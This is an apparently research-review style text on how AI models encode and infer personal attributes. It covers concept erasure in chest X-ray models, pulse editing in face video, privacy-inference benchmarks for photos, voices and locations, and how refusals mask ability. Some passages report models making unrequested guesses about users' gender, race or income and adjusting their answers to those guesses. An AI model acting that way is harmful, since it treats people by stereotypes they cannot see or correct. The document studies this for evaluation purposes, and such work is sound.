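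A model can encode race without using it to predict disease. Suppose an embedding contains two numbers, h₁ and h₂, that are independent and have equal variance. If the disease score is h₁ + h₂ and the best race score is h₁ − h₂, a probe can read race from the same numbers that the model uses for disease. But the two scores are uncorrelated, so knowing the race score does not help to predict the disease score, or vice versa. Glocker and colleagues conclude that a successful probe is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses the information. Strictly, it is necessary only if the probe can detect the information in whatever form the model encodes it.

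Glocker and colleagues also looked for an effect on the diagnoses. In MIMIC-CXR, the model wrongly classified 25% of sick Black patients as healthy, compared with 19% of sick White patients. Black patients in the data were younger on average and had different rates of disease, so they resampled the test set to match the groups on age and disease frequency. The rates then became 21% and 20%. Even after matching, a difference remained for fluid around the lungs. In CheXpert, the model detected 72% of cases in Black patients and 78% in White patients.

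Next, they trained a model to predict disease, race and sex together. It diagnosed disease no better than the ordinary disease model, and its race AUC was about 0.17 higher than the probe's AUC on the ordinary model. If the ordinary model had encoded race as strongly, the probe should have come closer. Plots of the embeddings also showed no obvious relationship between race and the main direction separating sick from healthy patients, though statistical tests found some small differences in the disease scores.

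Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the models used race, but warned that their methods could miss weak effects. Models with broader training may also behave differently. According to Sutariya and Petersen, the follow-up study *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* found larger differences between racial groups in the embeddings of a general X-ray model than in those of an ordinary disease model.

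MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* reports that the models best at predicting demographics also had the largest gaps in diagnostic accuracy between demographic groups. This is a correlation across models, so a third factor could cause both.

### How concept erasure works

Concept erasure is a more direct test, because it removes an attribute from the embeddings and leaves the rest as intact as possible. If the model's output changes, the model may have been using the attribute. A widely used method is LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), from the paper *LEACE* (2023). For a single attribute such as heart rate, its formula simplifies to

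r(x) = x − c · [β·(x − μ)] / (β·c)

Here x is the embedding of one clip and μ is the average embedding. The list c gives the covariance of each number in the embedding with heart rate, which measures how much they vary together. The list β contains the weights of the linear regression that best predicts heart rate from the embedding. The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute μ and c from clips with measured heart rates.
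2. Fit the regression to get β.
3. For each clip, calculate β·(x − μ), which is how far above or below average the regression places the heart rate.
4. Subtract just enough of c to bring that prediction back to the average.

Suppose an embedding has two uncorrelated numbers, each with an average of 0, and their variances are 1 and 4. Their covariances with heart rate, c, are (5, 10), so the regression weights, β, are (5/1, 10/4) = (5, 2.5). For a clip with the embedding (2, 0), the regression predicts a heart rate 10 beats per minute above average. Since β·c is 5 × 5 + 2.5 × 10 = 50, LEACE subtracts 10/50 of c, which is (1, 2). The new embedding is (1, −2), for which the regression predicts 5 − 5 = 0 beats above average. After LEACE edits the embeddings, the regression predicts the average heart rate for every clip.

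For a yes-or-no attribute, LEACE edits the embeddings so that both groups have the same average. The paper proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess on standard measures of loss if and only if these averages are equal. It also proves that LEACE makes them equal with the smallest average squared change to the embeddings.

Any damage to a model can change its output, so a fair test compares removing the information with removing a random direction of the same size. One paper ran this test on language models by erasing information about parts of speech before every layer in turn, because later layers might otherwise recompute it. In the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, this raised the error in predicting text from 0.66 to 1.84 bits per byte, while random erasure left it at 0.66, so the model evidently relied on the erased information. A cruder erasure method raised the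 error to 3.26, which would have exaggerated that reliance.

Another experiment in the paper erased part-of-speech information from one layer of the language model BERT at a time. Erasing it at layer 11 had the largest effect, although linear probes detect parts of speech best in earlier layers. A layer where a probe works well may therefore not be where the model most relies on the information.

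### What erasure leaves behind

Two groups can have the same average embedding even when their individual embeddings differ. For example, if one group's values are −1 and 1 equally often and the other group's are always 0, both averages are 0, but squaring the values separates the groups perfectly. A later layer of a neural network could separate them the same way.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even a linear score can rank people by an attribute after erasure. Suppose four people with a condition score 1, 1, 1 and −3, and everyone without it scores 0. Both groups average 0, but if you pair each person who has the condition with each person who doesn't, the one with the condition scores higher in three quarters of pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. The paper also distinguishes equal averages across everyone from equal averages within each category of the task. Women might average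 1 among sick patients and −1 among healthy ones, and men the reverse. If half of each sex is sick, the overall averages match, but a model could still tell men and women apart among sick patients.

Retraining a classifier can undo part of the effect of erasing a concept from its inputs. *LEACE* tested this on BERT embeddings of short biographies, from which a classifier predicted people's professions. Erasing gender from the embeddings reduced the gap between men and women in how often the classifier was right from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the altered embeddings raised the gap to 0.158.

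### Erasure in X-ray models

In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed 24 patient attributes, one at a time, from the embeddings of six models. They used a simpler linear method than LEACE and retrained the diagnostic classifier each time.

| Attribute | Probe AUC | Fall in diagnostic AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
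| Sex | 0.94 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

The hardest of these three attributes to read mattered most. The strength of an attribute's association with the diagnoses in the data explained about half of the variation in these falls, and the strength of its encoding added very little. Heart failure visibly affects the lungs, so features related to it are useful to a classifier. Because Kim and colleagues retrained the classifiers, their figures show how much diagnosis depended on each attribute. The original classifier might have used race, and a retrained one might have used a substitute instead.

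Removing race from the embeddings also barely changed the gap in diagnostic accuracy between racial groups, which went from 0.071 to 0.070. This suggests that the gap does not come from a simple race signal in the embeddings. However, a small neural network could still predict race from them after the removal, with an AUC of 0.91.

Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, measured both diagnostic errors and a different privacy risk. They used three frozen image encoders: BiomedCLIP, trained on biomedical images and text; DINOv2, trained on general images; and RAD-DINO, trained on X-rays. Linear probes on CheXpert images gave these AUCs:

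| Encoder | Age | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| DINOv2 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| RAD-DINO | 0.90 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

They then used LEACE to erase age, race and sex together from BiomedCLIP and RAD-DINO, and retrained small diagnostic networks on the result. With BiomedCLIP, sick patients under 40 had been 16.7 percentage points more likely to be declared healthy than those in the largest age group. Erasure reduced this gap to 5.4 points, and reduced the gap with RAD-DINO from 13.6 to 10.1 points. Diagnostic AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.02. The gap between Black and White patients also fell with BiomedCLIP, from 9.5 to 4.4 points, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out no change.

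These results are evidence that the networks had used information related to age, though they do not isolate age itself. Askari and Golnari erased three attributes at once and do not describe a comparison with random directions. With BiomedCLIP, the gap for patients over 80 changed from 2.7 points in their favour to 3.5 points against them, so erasure did not help every age group.

Kim and colleagues had removed age together with two heart conditions and found no systematic narrowing of age gaps. The results probably differ because the studies used different measures. Kim and colleagues compared AUCs, which depend on how well a model ranks patients within each group, while Askari and Golnari used a fixed threshold for declaring a patient healthy. If a model gives every young patient a slightly healthier score, it misses more of their illnesses at that threshold, but their ranking and AUC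 stay the same. An evaluator who looks only at AUC could therefore miss this use of age.

Askari and Golnari measured privacy risk by testing whether an attacker could tell that a patient's X-rays were in the training data. Erasing demographic information made no meaningful difference to this risk, so it is not a general privacy protection. With RAD-DINO and a small neural network, the attacker's AUC was 0.907 before erasure and 0.913 after. Using a linear classifier on the same encoder instead reduced the AUC to 0.694 with no loss of diagnostic accuracy.

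Nor did LEACE remove all of the demographic information. Askari and Golnari trained new probes on RAD-DINO before and after erasure:

| Attribute | Linear probe, before | Linear probe, after | Small neural network, before | Small neural network, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.872 | 0.511 | 0.853 | 0.692 |
| Race | 0.802 | 0.541 | 0.804 | 0.666 |
| Sex | 0.998 | 0.683 | 0.998 | 0.994 |

A neural network could still predict sex almost perfectly after LEACE had supposedly erased it. So if a diagnostic network's output does not change after erasure, the network may never have used the attribute, or it may still have access to it.

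### Changing the signal in the input

An evaluator can avoid some of these problems by changing the picture or video instead of the model. If two inputs differ only in one signal, any consistent difference in the output must come from that signal, wherever and however the model encodes it. This also works for a closed model whose embeddings the evaluator cannot see.

In *AI alignment in medical imaging*, Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2026) developed a test of whether a diagnostic model uses attributes such as race when it analyzes chest X-rays. They trained an image generator to separate race from everything else in an X-ray and produce versions of the same image for different races. A statistical test then checks whether the model's predictions change between versions. On artificial benchmarks, the method detected 96.1% of biased models but also flagged 22.0% of fair ones. On real X-rays,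 it detected about 96% of strongly biased models and flagged about 15% of the least biased ones.

The test depends on the generator changing race and nothing else, which is hard to check when nobody knows which features carry race. Black patients in CheXpert are several years younger on average than White patients. A generator that learns from these images might make the lungs look younger when it changes the race label from White to Black. The diagnosis could then change because of age, and the test would count the change as an effect of race.

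The pulse is better suited to this kind of test, because researchers know what the signal looks like and can measure whether an edit worked. Zhou and colleagues built a system that changes the pulse in a face video to a requested rate. It compresses the video into a representation, combines that with a text instruction such as "Heart rate 90 bpm", and reconstructs the face with a different pattern of colour changes. On three datasets, the requested rate and the rate POS measured differed by an average of 9.8 to 11.1 beats per minute. On PURE, with a target of 120 beats per minute, the new system had an error of 10.4, compared with 16.7 for an older method called PulseEdit.

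These figures call for some caution because Zhou and colleagues used POS in training as well as evaluation, so the system may have learned to produce edits that score well with that method in particular. With six other methods, the error at a target of 120 was between 10.1 and 14.5. The percentage errors also don't match the errors in beats. At a target of 60, an average error of 9.2 beats must be 15.4%, but the paper reports 8.2%. Anyone who uses such edits should measure the pulse in every edited clip.

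The edits also change more than the pulse. On PURE, the reported image signal-to-noise ratio of about 39 decibels corresponds to a typical pixel error of 2.9 steps on the 255-step scale, nearly four times the 0.75-step change that Verkruysse and colleagues measured for the pulse itself. Some of the original pulse can remain, and the new pulse is a smooth, regular wave without natural variation between beats. The system replaces only the face, so skin on the neck and hands still shows the original pulse.

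### A pulse-editing test for a multimodal model

To test whether a model uses job applicants' pulses when it rates how nervous they seem, an evaluator could film 60 people in mock interviews and make several versions of each clip. The model would see each version in a new conversation, with the same sound and the same question, which would not mention heart rate.

| Version | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Original | Gives the ordinary rating |
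| Edited to the person's own heart rate | Shows the effect of the editing software |
| Edited to 70 beats per minute | Gives the rating with a slow pulse |
| Edited to 100 beats per minute | Gives the rating with a fast pulse |
| Colour changes of equal size without a regular rhythm | Shows whether any flicker affects the rating |
| Pulse of 100, amplified until it is easily visible | Checks whether the test can detect a strong signal |

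The main comparison is between the versions with pulses of 70 and 100 beats per minute, because editing damages both similarly. Comparing an edited clip with the original would confuse the effect of the pulse with that of the damage. The evaluator should measure the pulse in the frames as the model receives them, and decide beforehand how far apart the two pulses must be for a pair to count. With typical errors of about 10 beats per minute, some pairs would be much closer than the intended 30.

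The target pulse rates must also be distinguishable at the sampled frame rate. At one frame per second, rates of 60 and 120 beats per minute both complete a whole number of beats between frames. The skin would have the same colour in every frame of both clips, so even a model that used the pulse could not tell them apart. Rates of 70 and 100 would appear as rhythms of 10 and 20 per minute, and the clips must be long enough to show them. Zhou and colleagues edited 128 frames at a time, or about 4 seconds at 30 frames per second, so a longer video would need several edited pieces whose pulse waves join smoothly.

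Models can give different ratings to the same clip, so the evaluator should average several answers for each version. Suppose the fast pulse raises ratings by an average of 0.3 points on a ten-point scale, and the effect varies between people with a standard deviation of 1 point. With 60 people, the standard error is 1/√60, or 0.13, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.55. This would be some evidence that the model uses the pulse.

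A result near zero needs similar care. Askari and Golnari set limits in advance for a negligible association, then checked whether the whole confidence interval lay within them. An evaluator could do the same, for instance by treating a change of less than 0.2 points in either direction as negligible. With 60 people and the variation above, the interval would extend 0.25 points on either side of the average, too wide to fit within those limits. The test would need about 100 people even if the average difference were exactly zero.

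Even if the edits have a negligible effect on nervousness ratings, they could still affect hiring recommendations or summaries. The edits could also miss an effect that depends on other signals. In a real interview, a fast pulse may come with a flushed face and quick breathing, and a model might use the pulse only when these signs agree. To test for this, the evaluator could include some applicants who had just climbed stairs and edit their pulses in the same way.

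### When erasure and editing disagree

An evaluator with access to the model's internals can run both kinds of test. If editing the pulse still changes the ratings after the evaluator erases heart rate from the embeddings, the model may encode the pulse in a nonlinear form. It could also be using a code tool to measure the pulse from the original file, which the record of tool calls would show.

If erasure changes the ratings but editing does not, this instead suggests that the erased direction contained something besides the pulse. For example, if people with fast pulses in the labelled clips also looked flushed, LEACE would remove part of the model's information about flushed faces. The evaluator could test this by fitting LEACE again on clips edited to have random heart rates, so that appearance no longer predicts heart rate. If erasure then has no more effect than removing a random direction,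 the first result probably came from the flushed faces.

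## What models infer when asked, and what a refusal hides

The simplest way to test whether a model can infer an attribute is to ask for it. An evaluator gives the model a photograph or recording, asks for the person's age, accent or income, and compares the answer with the truth. This also works on closed models, because it needs no access to embeddings. Correct answers are fairly easy to interpret, but wrong answers and refusals are not.

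### How a direct question becomes a score

Staab and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 using online comments, and Tömekçe and colleagues applied it to images in 2024. *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) credits the 2024 study with showing that vision-language models can extract sensitive facts that a photo does not explicitly show. Later benchmarks extend the method to photo collections, social media posts and voices.

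The evaluator needs a fixed list of attributes. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks*, first tried existing pairs of images and text from Reddit without such a list. A model might name five attributes for one image and thirteen different ones for the next, so the researchers could not compare the results. The evaluator also needs to know each person's true attributes, which can come from the person, public records or annotators. Some researchers invent the people instead.

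Scoring requires judgment because models answer in free text. Most benchmarks use another language model to judge, for example, how correct "works in education" is when the true answer is "primary school teacher". For ordered attributes such as income, many benchmarks give partial credit for a near miss.

Partial credit can raise the score a model gets by guessing. Suppose income has five equally common levels and an answer loses a quarter of a point for each level it is off. A model that always answers with the middle level gets 1 point for a fifth of the people, 0.75 for two fifths and 0.5 for the remaining two fifths. It scores 70 out of 100 without using the input. If only exact answers counted, it would score 20.

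### Invented users and real photo collections

Li and colleagues built PRISM, a set of more than 500 fictional social media users. A program draws 12 attributes for each user from distributions based on population statistics. Language models then write life events, posts and picture descriptions to match, and an image generator produces the pictures. Six general models had to recover the attributes, and two language models rated their answers from 0 to 100. These are some of the scores for Gemini:

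| Attribute | Text only | Text and pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 15.2 | 99.8 |
| Occupation | 71.1 | 78.4 |
| Age | 4.7 | 66.0 |
| Location | 50.6 | 56.4 |
| Health | 38.8 | 50.7 |
| Education | 4.0 | 7.2 |
| Income | 0.4 | 1.2 |

All six models inferred occupation easily but struggled with income, where none scored above 6. These scores depend partly on how often a model gives a definite answer. Gemini scored 15.2 for sex when it had only text, while random guessing would score about 50, so it must have given no definite answer for most users. Its rise to 99.8 with pictures reflects both the information in them and more frequent definite answers.

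The income score looks odd for a similar reason. PRISM draws each user's income to fit their occupation, so a model that identifies the occupation could estimate the income reasonably well. Gemini usually identified the occupation correctly but scored only 1.2 on income. Either the models mostly left income blank or the judges required a precise figure. Twenty computer science students who tried the task on a sample of users scored 0 on income.

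For PAPI, a benchmark of real photo collections, Liu and colleagues recruited 251 volunteers from 31 occupations, who each chose ten photos and reported 12 facts about themselves. In inferring these facts from the photos, Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 79.7 out of 100 with a carefully tuned prompt, and 90.5 when the researchers split the work into several stages and combined the results. People averaged 75.5 and took about eleven and a half minutes per volunteer, while the staged system took less than three and a half. With five photos instead of ten, Claude averaged 62.2 using the tuned prompt.

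A random photo album would probably reveal less than the photos in this study, because the volunteers chose photos that subtly reflected their attributes and the researchers checked that the photos matched those attributes. Some volunteers supplied similar public images instead of their own, so those images do not show the person whose income or health the model had to infer.

### Voices

In *HearSay Benchmark*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 22,064 recordings, mostly from public lectures. They took most labels from speakers' biographies and public records, discarded any that those sources did not state outright, and had people check the rest. The nine open models averaged 92.9% on gender. Scores on income ranged from 0.05% for GPT-4o-Audio, which declined nearly every question, to 61.2% for Qwen3-Omni-Flash.

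They also played the models empty recordings to see how each one answers without a voice. This control casts doubt on some of the higher scores. MERaLiON came second on income, with 51.7%, but it was one of two models whose answers had much the same distribution with or without a voice. It may have scored well because the answer it usually gives happened to be common in the data.

In another control, the models received a transcript instead of the audio. Even the best transcript scores were well below chance, which Wang and colleagues take as confirmation that the information lies in the voice. But guessing would not produce scores that low, so the models probably declined to answer or gave vague replies. A fair comparison would have required them to choose an answer with both the audio and the transcript.

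The wording of the question can matter as much as the choice of model. In *The Man Behind the Sound* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), more elaborate standing instructions raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on gender from 82.2% to 99.2% but lowered Qwen2-Audio's from 98.1% to 92.2%, so Gemini overtook Qwen2-Audio. Asking for reasons lowered most scores. Qwen2-Audio identified 39.6% of accents when asked only for an answer and 26.7% when also asked for reasons, compared with 4.9% for random guessing.

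The same researchers built AP²-Com, a set of 80 profiles with 12 attributes each. Their best system, which combines an audio model with a language model, averaged 86.7 out of 100. They report that it beats people, but that comparison covers only three profiles.

### The location of ordinary photos

Location is one of the clearest successes of general models. For *MMDT*, a broad safety benchmark, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,816 Google Street View images of ordinary streets without landmarks. From a single image, GPT-4o achieved the following accuracy:

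| Level of detail | Street with readable text | Street without text |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 98.2% | 93.6% |
| State or province | 75.4% | 62.6% |
| City | 60.2% | 47.1% |
| Postal code | 27.1% | 15.5% |

The model could often name the city without signs, though signs helped. It got 37% of postal codes right when it had four views from the same spot and some readable text. The country figures are less impressive than they look, because the images come from only nine countries and the results include no baseline for always guessing the most common one.

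*GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with three elite players of GeoGuessr, a game in which people work out where a Street View image was taken. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right country for 91.2% of 500 scenes, Gemini 3 Pro for 90.4% and GPT-5 for 88.4%. The three players scored between 90% and 97%. Some of the players' clues were specific to Street View, such as the camera quality or the car that carries the camera. If models use these clues too, they may do worse on holiday photos.

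Talreja and colleagues also asked for the evidence behind each answer and scored how well it matched an expert's list. The players' lists averaged 56.7 when scored against one another, and the best model, GPT-4.1, scored 43.7. Llama 3.2 scored 24.0 and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 22.4, scarcely better than the 18.1 scored by a language model that was given the location but not the picture. Yet these two small models named the right country about 60% of the time. Evaluators therefore can't rely on a plausible explanation as proof that a model based its inference on the image.

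### Why benchmarks disagree about income

| Benchmark | Material | Best income score | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Posts and pictures of invented users | 5.4 | Accuracy as two language models rate it |
| HearSay | Voice recordings, mostly lectures | 61.2 | A correct answer |
| AP²-Com | Sound clips assembled into profiles | 87.5 | Closeness to the true value |
| PAPI | Ten photos per person | 93.6 | Closeness to the true value |

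The two benchmarks with the highest scores give credit for near misses, so even a blind guess might do well on them. Both also report results from multi-stage systems rather than from a single question. These scores therefore don't show that photos reveal income 17 times better than posts do.

The source of the true answers also matters. In a set of invented people, a model may only have to recover the stereotypes that another model used to write them. AP²-Com is an especially clear example. Experts searched for sounds typical of each attribute, and the researchers then assigned those sounds and attributes to real speakers at random. A speaker's voice therefore contains no information about their assigned income. A high score means that the model associates the same sounds with wealth as the experts do, but those associations may not match how wealthy people live.

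Labels from annotators have a related weakness. *Which private attributes do VLMs agree on and predict well?* (2026) points out that each of the 22,167 photos in VISPR, a dataset that several privacy benchmarks draw on, had a single annotator, so there is no way to tell how often a second person would have disagreed. Tsaprazlis and colleagues had two or three people answer the same questions about 65 images. The annotators agreed more than 90% of the time on objective matters, such as whether medical information was visible, but only 55% to 68% of the time on ethnicity, emotional state and lifestyle. A model that matches one annotator's guess about ethnicity may simply share that person's assumptions.

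A model tested on public material may recall an answer instead of inferring it. The lectures in HearSay, for example, come with published biographies, so a model that recognised a well-known speaker could remember their education. To prevent this, Xu and colleagues used only street images from after 2023, and AP²-Com includes a second set made from television series that premiered after September 2024. These precautions worked for the models of the time, but they weaken with each new generation, whose training data may include the same streets and series.

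### When the model declines

MMDT shows that a model may still be able to infer an attribute that it declines or fails to state. Xu and colleagues asked models for the age and ethnicity of people in selfies and identity photos of 29 people. The table gives the share of age questions that each model declined and the share it answered to within five years. The last column shows how accurate the model could have been if it had answered every question.

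| Model | Declined | Correct, of all questions | Correct, of answers given | Possible accuracy without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 3.5% | 72.4% | 75.0% | 72–76% |
| LLaVA-34B | 3.5% | 69.0% | 71.4% | 69–72% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.4% | 15.8% | 72.8% | 16–94% |
| Claude, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2, CogVLM | 100% | 0% | None given | 0–100% |

The last column gives the range of accuracy a model could have had if it had answered every question. If a model answers a share c of the questions and gets a share a of those right, its score is c × a. It might have got all of the remaining questions wrong or all of them right, so its accuracy would lie between c × a and c × a + (1 − c). That range is narrow for GPT-4V, but for Claude it covers every possible accuracy, so the test doesn't show whether Claude can estimate age, only what it does when asked.

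Gemini 1.5 Pro seems far worse than GPT-4V by overall score, but it is nearly as accurate when it answers, though it may have answered the easier photos. A gap remains on ethnicity, where about 49% of the answers Gemini gave were right, compared with about 89% of GPT-4V's. GPT-4V's percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 29, which suggests it saw only one photo per person. Its 72.4% on age therefore has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 54% to 85%.

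GPT-4o declined every question about faces but was the best model at locating streets. Hardly any model declined questions about location. This difference in refusals reflects what developers taught their models to treat as private, but a street image can reveal a home address just as a face can reveal an age.

In HearSay, Qwen3-Omni-Flash had the highest income score of all 13 models and declined only 0.35% of the income questions. When Wang and colleagues added an instruction not to infer personal attributes, it declined all of them. The model's weights were the same in both tests, so its ability to infer income had not changed.

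Automated scoring misses some refusals. GPT-4o-Audio correctly answered only 4.3% of questions about a speaker's gender, and the benchmark recorded refusals for 63.4%. The model supposedly answered the remaining 36.6%, but only about 12% of those answers were right, while guessing between two options would get about half right. Most of the supposed answers were probably evasive replies that the scoring program counted as wrong.

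Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately count refusals as failures in *MultiPriv*, which tests whether models can find personal details in images and link them to one person. This is reasonable for measuring what an ordinary user could get from the product, and they report refusal rates separately. But because refusals lower the risk score, GPT-4o's 0.34 for finding personal details does not show that it is less able than the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B, which scored 0.38.

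### Separating refusal, poor prompting and inability

A score of zero can come from a refusal, a question that does not suit the model, or a lack of ability. An evaluator can tell these apart by changing one thing at a time while keeping the recordings, the people and the scoring the same.

The best way to tell what a refusal hides is to compare the released model with a version trained to follow instructions but not to decline. Usually only the developer has such a version. If it estimates ages well and the released model declines, the model has the ability and a policy hides it. The raw model from before any instruction training is a poorer substitute because it may continue the text of a question instead of answering it, so a failure could again be due to the prompt.

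When a model gives vague answers, the evaluator can use forced choice, for example by offering four equally common age bands and no option to abstain. A model that can't infer age would then score about 25%. With access to the weights, the evaluator can also compare the probabilities the model gives to the four options, even if it would normally say something else. If the scores stay near 25%, the evaluator should check whether the answers vary between people. A model that chooses the same band for everyone might be guessing, or it might be avoiding the question.

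A model's refusal policy may still affect its answers when the question is less direct. To avoid refusals, Tsaprazlis and colleagues asked models whether an attribute could be inferred from an image instead of asking for its value. The models still reported ethnicity about 25% less often than people did, although they tended to over-report other attributes. The lower rate for ethnicity might come from caution left over from training or from a real difference in judgement.

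Worked examples in the prompt help when a model has the ability but misunderstands the task, because they show the expected format, categories and level of detail. The examples should use people who do not appear in the test, and the evaluator should repeat the test with the answers in the examples shuffled. If the shuffled answers help as much as the correct ones, the examples taught the model only the format.

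Bad examples can also hide an ability. *The Man Behind the Sound* describes a defence that puts recordings of ten people in the prompt with their attributes mixed up. This lowered the best system's average score on the other AP²-Com profiles from 86.7 to 58.3. Wang and colleagues call this "in-context unlearning", but the model's weights stay the same and it forgets nothing. An evaluator who accidentally mixed up the attributes in their examples could wrongly conclude that the model lacks the ability.

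The remaining step before further training is to try tools and staged procedures, like the one that raised Claude's score on PAPI. A report of a negative result should describe the whole set-up and name an attribute of similar difficulty that the model did infer under the same procedure. Otherwise, the procedure may be the cause of the negative result.

### What further training can show

If prompting fails, the evaluator can train the model on labelled cases and test it on new people. Training usually overcomes both refusals and misunderstandings, so it gives a high estimate of what someone with access to the weights could obtain. This estimate is not a strict upper limit, because more data or a better method might obtain more. It can also overstate what the model could infer before training, if the training creates the ability.

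The number of examples helps to distinguish a new ability from one that was already there. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an audio model can tell two regional accents apart. The model refuses to say, so the evaluator trains copies of it on different numbers of labelled recordings. As a control, the evaluator gives the same training to a model with the same design but random weights. The results might look like this:

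| Labelled recordings | Model under test | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 84% | 51% |
| 256 | 88% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 82% |

Sixteen labels with two equally likely values contain at most 16 bits of information. This is enough to indicate which word belongs to which group of voices, but hardly enough to teach a model what the accents sound like. The model under test must have had most of that knowledge before this training. If it had stayed near 50% accuracy until it had seen thousands of recordings and then improved along with the control, it would probably have learned the distinction from the training.

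The comparison with random weights can mislead because a model that processes audio well may quickly learn any new distinction, even one absent from its training. The evaluator can check this by training another copy of the model to distinguish two equally subtle distortions invented for the test. If 16 examples are enough for that too, fast learning on the accents is not evidence that the model could already distinguish them.

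A stricter test keeps the attribute out of the training. The evaluator trains the model to answer direct questions about other things, such as whether a recording was made indoors, and then asks about accents. If the model now names them correctly, the training cannot have taught it the accents, because it contained no accent labels, and can only have made the model more likely to answer. A failure would be less informative, since the model may have learned to answer only the kinds of question it was trained on.

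Many cases will fall in between. For instance, a few dozen examples might teach the model names for accents that its embeddings already separate. Whether to call the result a latent ability or a new one is partly a matter of definition. A developer who is about to publish the weights can leave that question open and report how many labelled people and how much compute the training took, and how accurate the model was on new people. Anyone could collect sixteen recordings, but ten thousand with reliable labels would cost about as much to collect for this model as for a purpose-built classifier.

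## Inferences that nobody requested

Most people who give a model a recording want a summary, a translation or some advice, not a guess about the speaker. The model may still make one and adapt its tone, advice or decisions to it. In the test by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot set to treat the user as poor stopped offering direct flights. Similarly, a caller who sounds elderly might get simpler instructions, and one who sounds foreign might get shorter ones. Neither caller would see the guess or have a chance to correct it.

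### Ungrounded and unwanted inferences

OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), a safety report released with the model, covers the risk of ungrounded inferences, which the input does not support. Its examples include answers to the question "who is more dangerous?" about people in a picture. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of inference from a voice. Ungrounded inferences are those that nobody could make from the audio alone, such as inferences about a speaker's intelligence, religious beliefs or criminal history. "Sensitive trait attribution" covers traits that a listener could plausibly hear, such as accent or nationality.

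A correct inference can also be unwanted. Suppose a model summarises a video interview. If it calls the applicant unintelligent because she hesitates, the statement is ungrounded, even if she would do badly on an intelligence test. If it notes that her heart was beating 110 times a minute, the video may fully support the statement, but she agreed to an interview, not a medical measurement. One sentence can have both problems, for example by reporting her pulse correctly and concluding that she is lying.

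For *Through Their Eyes*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people in China about what AI models infer from their photos and videos. One recalled sending an AI app only a photo of themselves and being terrified when it displayed their name and the place where they had taken the photo. The location could have come from the scenery or from coordinates stored in the file, but the name probably came from another source, such as the user's account.

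Some people want models to make inferences about faces. Blind users who tested GPT-4V through the app Be My Eyes asked it to describe the faces of people they met, which sighted people can see for themselves. If a developer makes a model refuse every question about a face, these users lose useful information.

A fixed list of ungrounded inferences is hard to draw up because people can be wrong about what a recording contains, as radiologists were about whether X-rays reveal a patient's race. Whether an inference is grounded also depends on the model's input. For example, a single frame of a video call can't support a statement about heart rate.

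### Guesses from neutral questions

Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DAIQ*, tested how readily language models guess about users without evidence. They gave 18 models 212 written questions about education, finance, healthcare, hospitality, media and technology, such as "How do I improve my credit score?", having removed any with names, pronouns or other clues to the author. They asked the models to infer the author's gender, race, socioeconomic status, location and education. Since the questions contained no evidence of these traits, the right response was to abstain.

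GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 assigned nearly every attribute to nearly every author. GPT-5 almost always abstained, and Claude Haiku 4.5 abstained more than its predecessor, so more capable models do not inevitably make these inferences. Some models abstained only on the attributes that audits usually cover. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, seldom guessed race or gender but assigned an education level to more than 95% of authors.

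Most models tended to guess that authors were male, and when they named a race it was nearly always White. They also assumed that authors were well off, urban and highly educated. Many models gave no particular reason for choosing "male", but justified "female" by pointing to caregiving, empathy or travel planning. The pattern hardly changed when the researchers varied the randomness of the answers.

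These rates probably overstate how often the models would guess in an ordinary conversation without being asked to. The instructions told each model to look for clues and choose the best option, and offered only two options per attribute, with no "unknown", so a model that guessed was partly following instructions. The test does show which groups a model defaults to when it has to guess.

Panda and colleagues also tested whether a model's guess about gender affects its normal answers. They compared the model's normal answer to each question with answers it wrote for a man and for a woman, using an embedding model to measure differences in meaning. If the guess affects the normal answer, that answer should be closer to the version for the guessed gender.

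| Model | Guessed gender | Questions | Distance to version for guessed gender | Distance to version for other gender | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | Male | 157 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Female | 53 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Male | 57 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Female | 82 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Male | 105 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.28 |
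| Llama 3.3 70B | Female | 64 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.23 |

Cohen's d expresses a difference in standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. All six differences are statistically significant and point the same way, provided the figures are distances. Cosine distance, a common measure for such embeddings, is 0 for texts with the same meaning and around 1 for unrelated ones, so values above 0.9 would be strange for two answers to the same question. If the figures are similarities instead, the normal answers were closer to the version for the other gender.

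Even if the figures are distances, they do not show that the guess caused the difference. GPT-4.1 mini guessed that a question about the benefits of mutual funds came from a man. Its answer for a woman added planning for major financial goals, while its normal answer and its answer for a man did not. This could happen if the model treats men as the standard audience for financial advice, without forming any view of the particular user.

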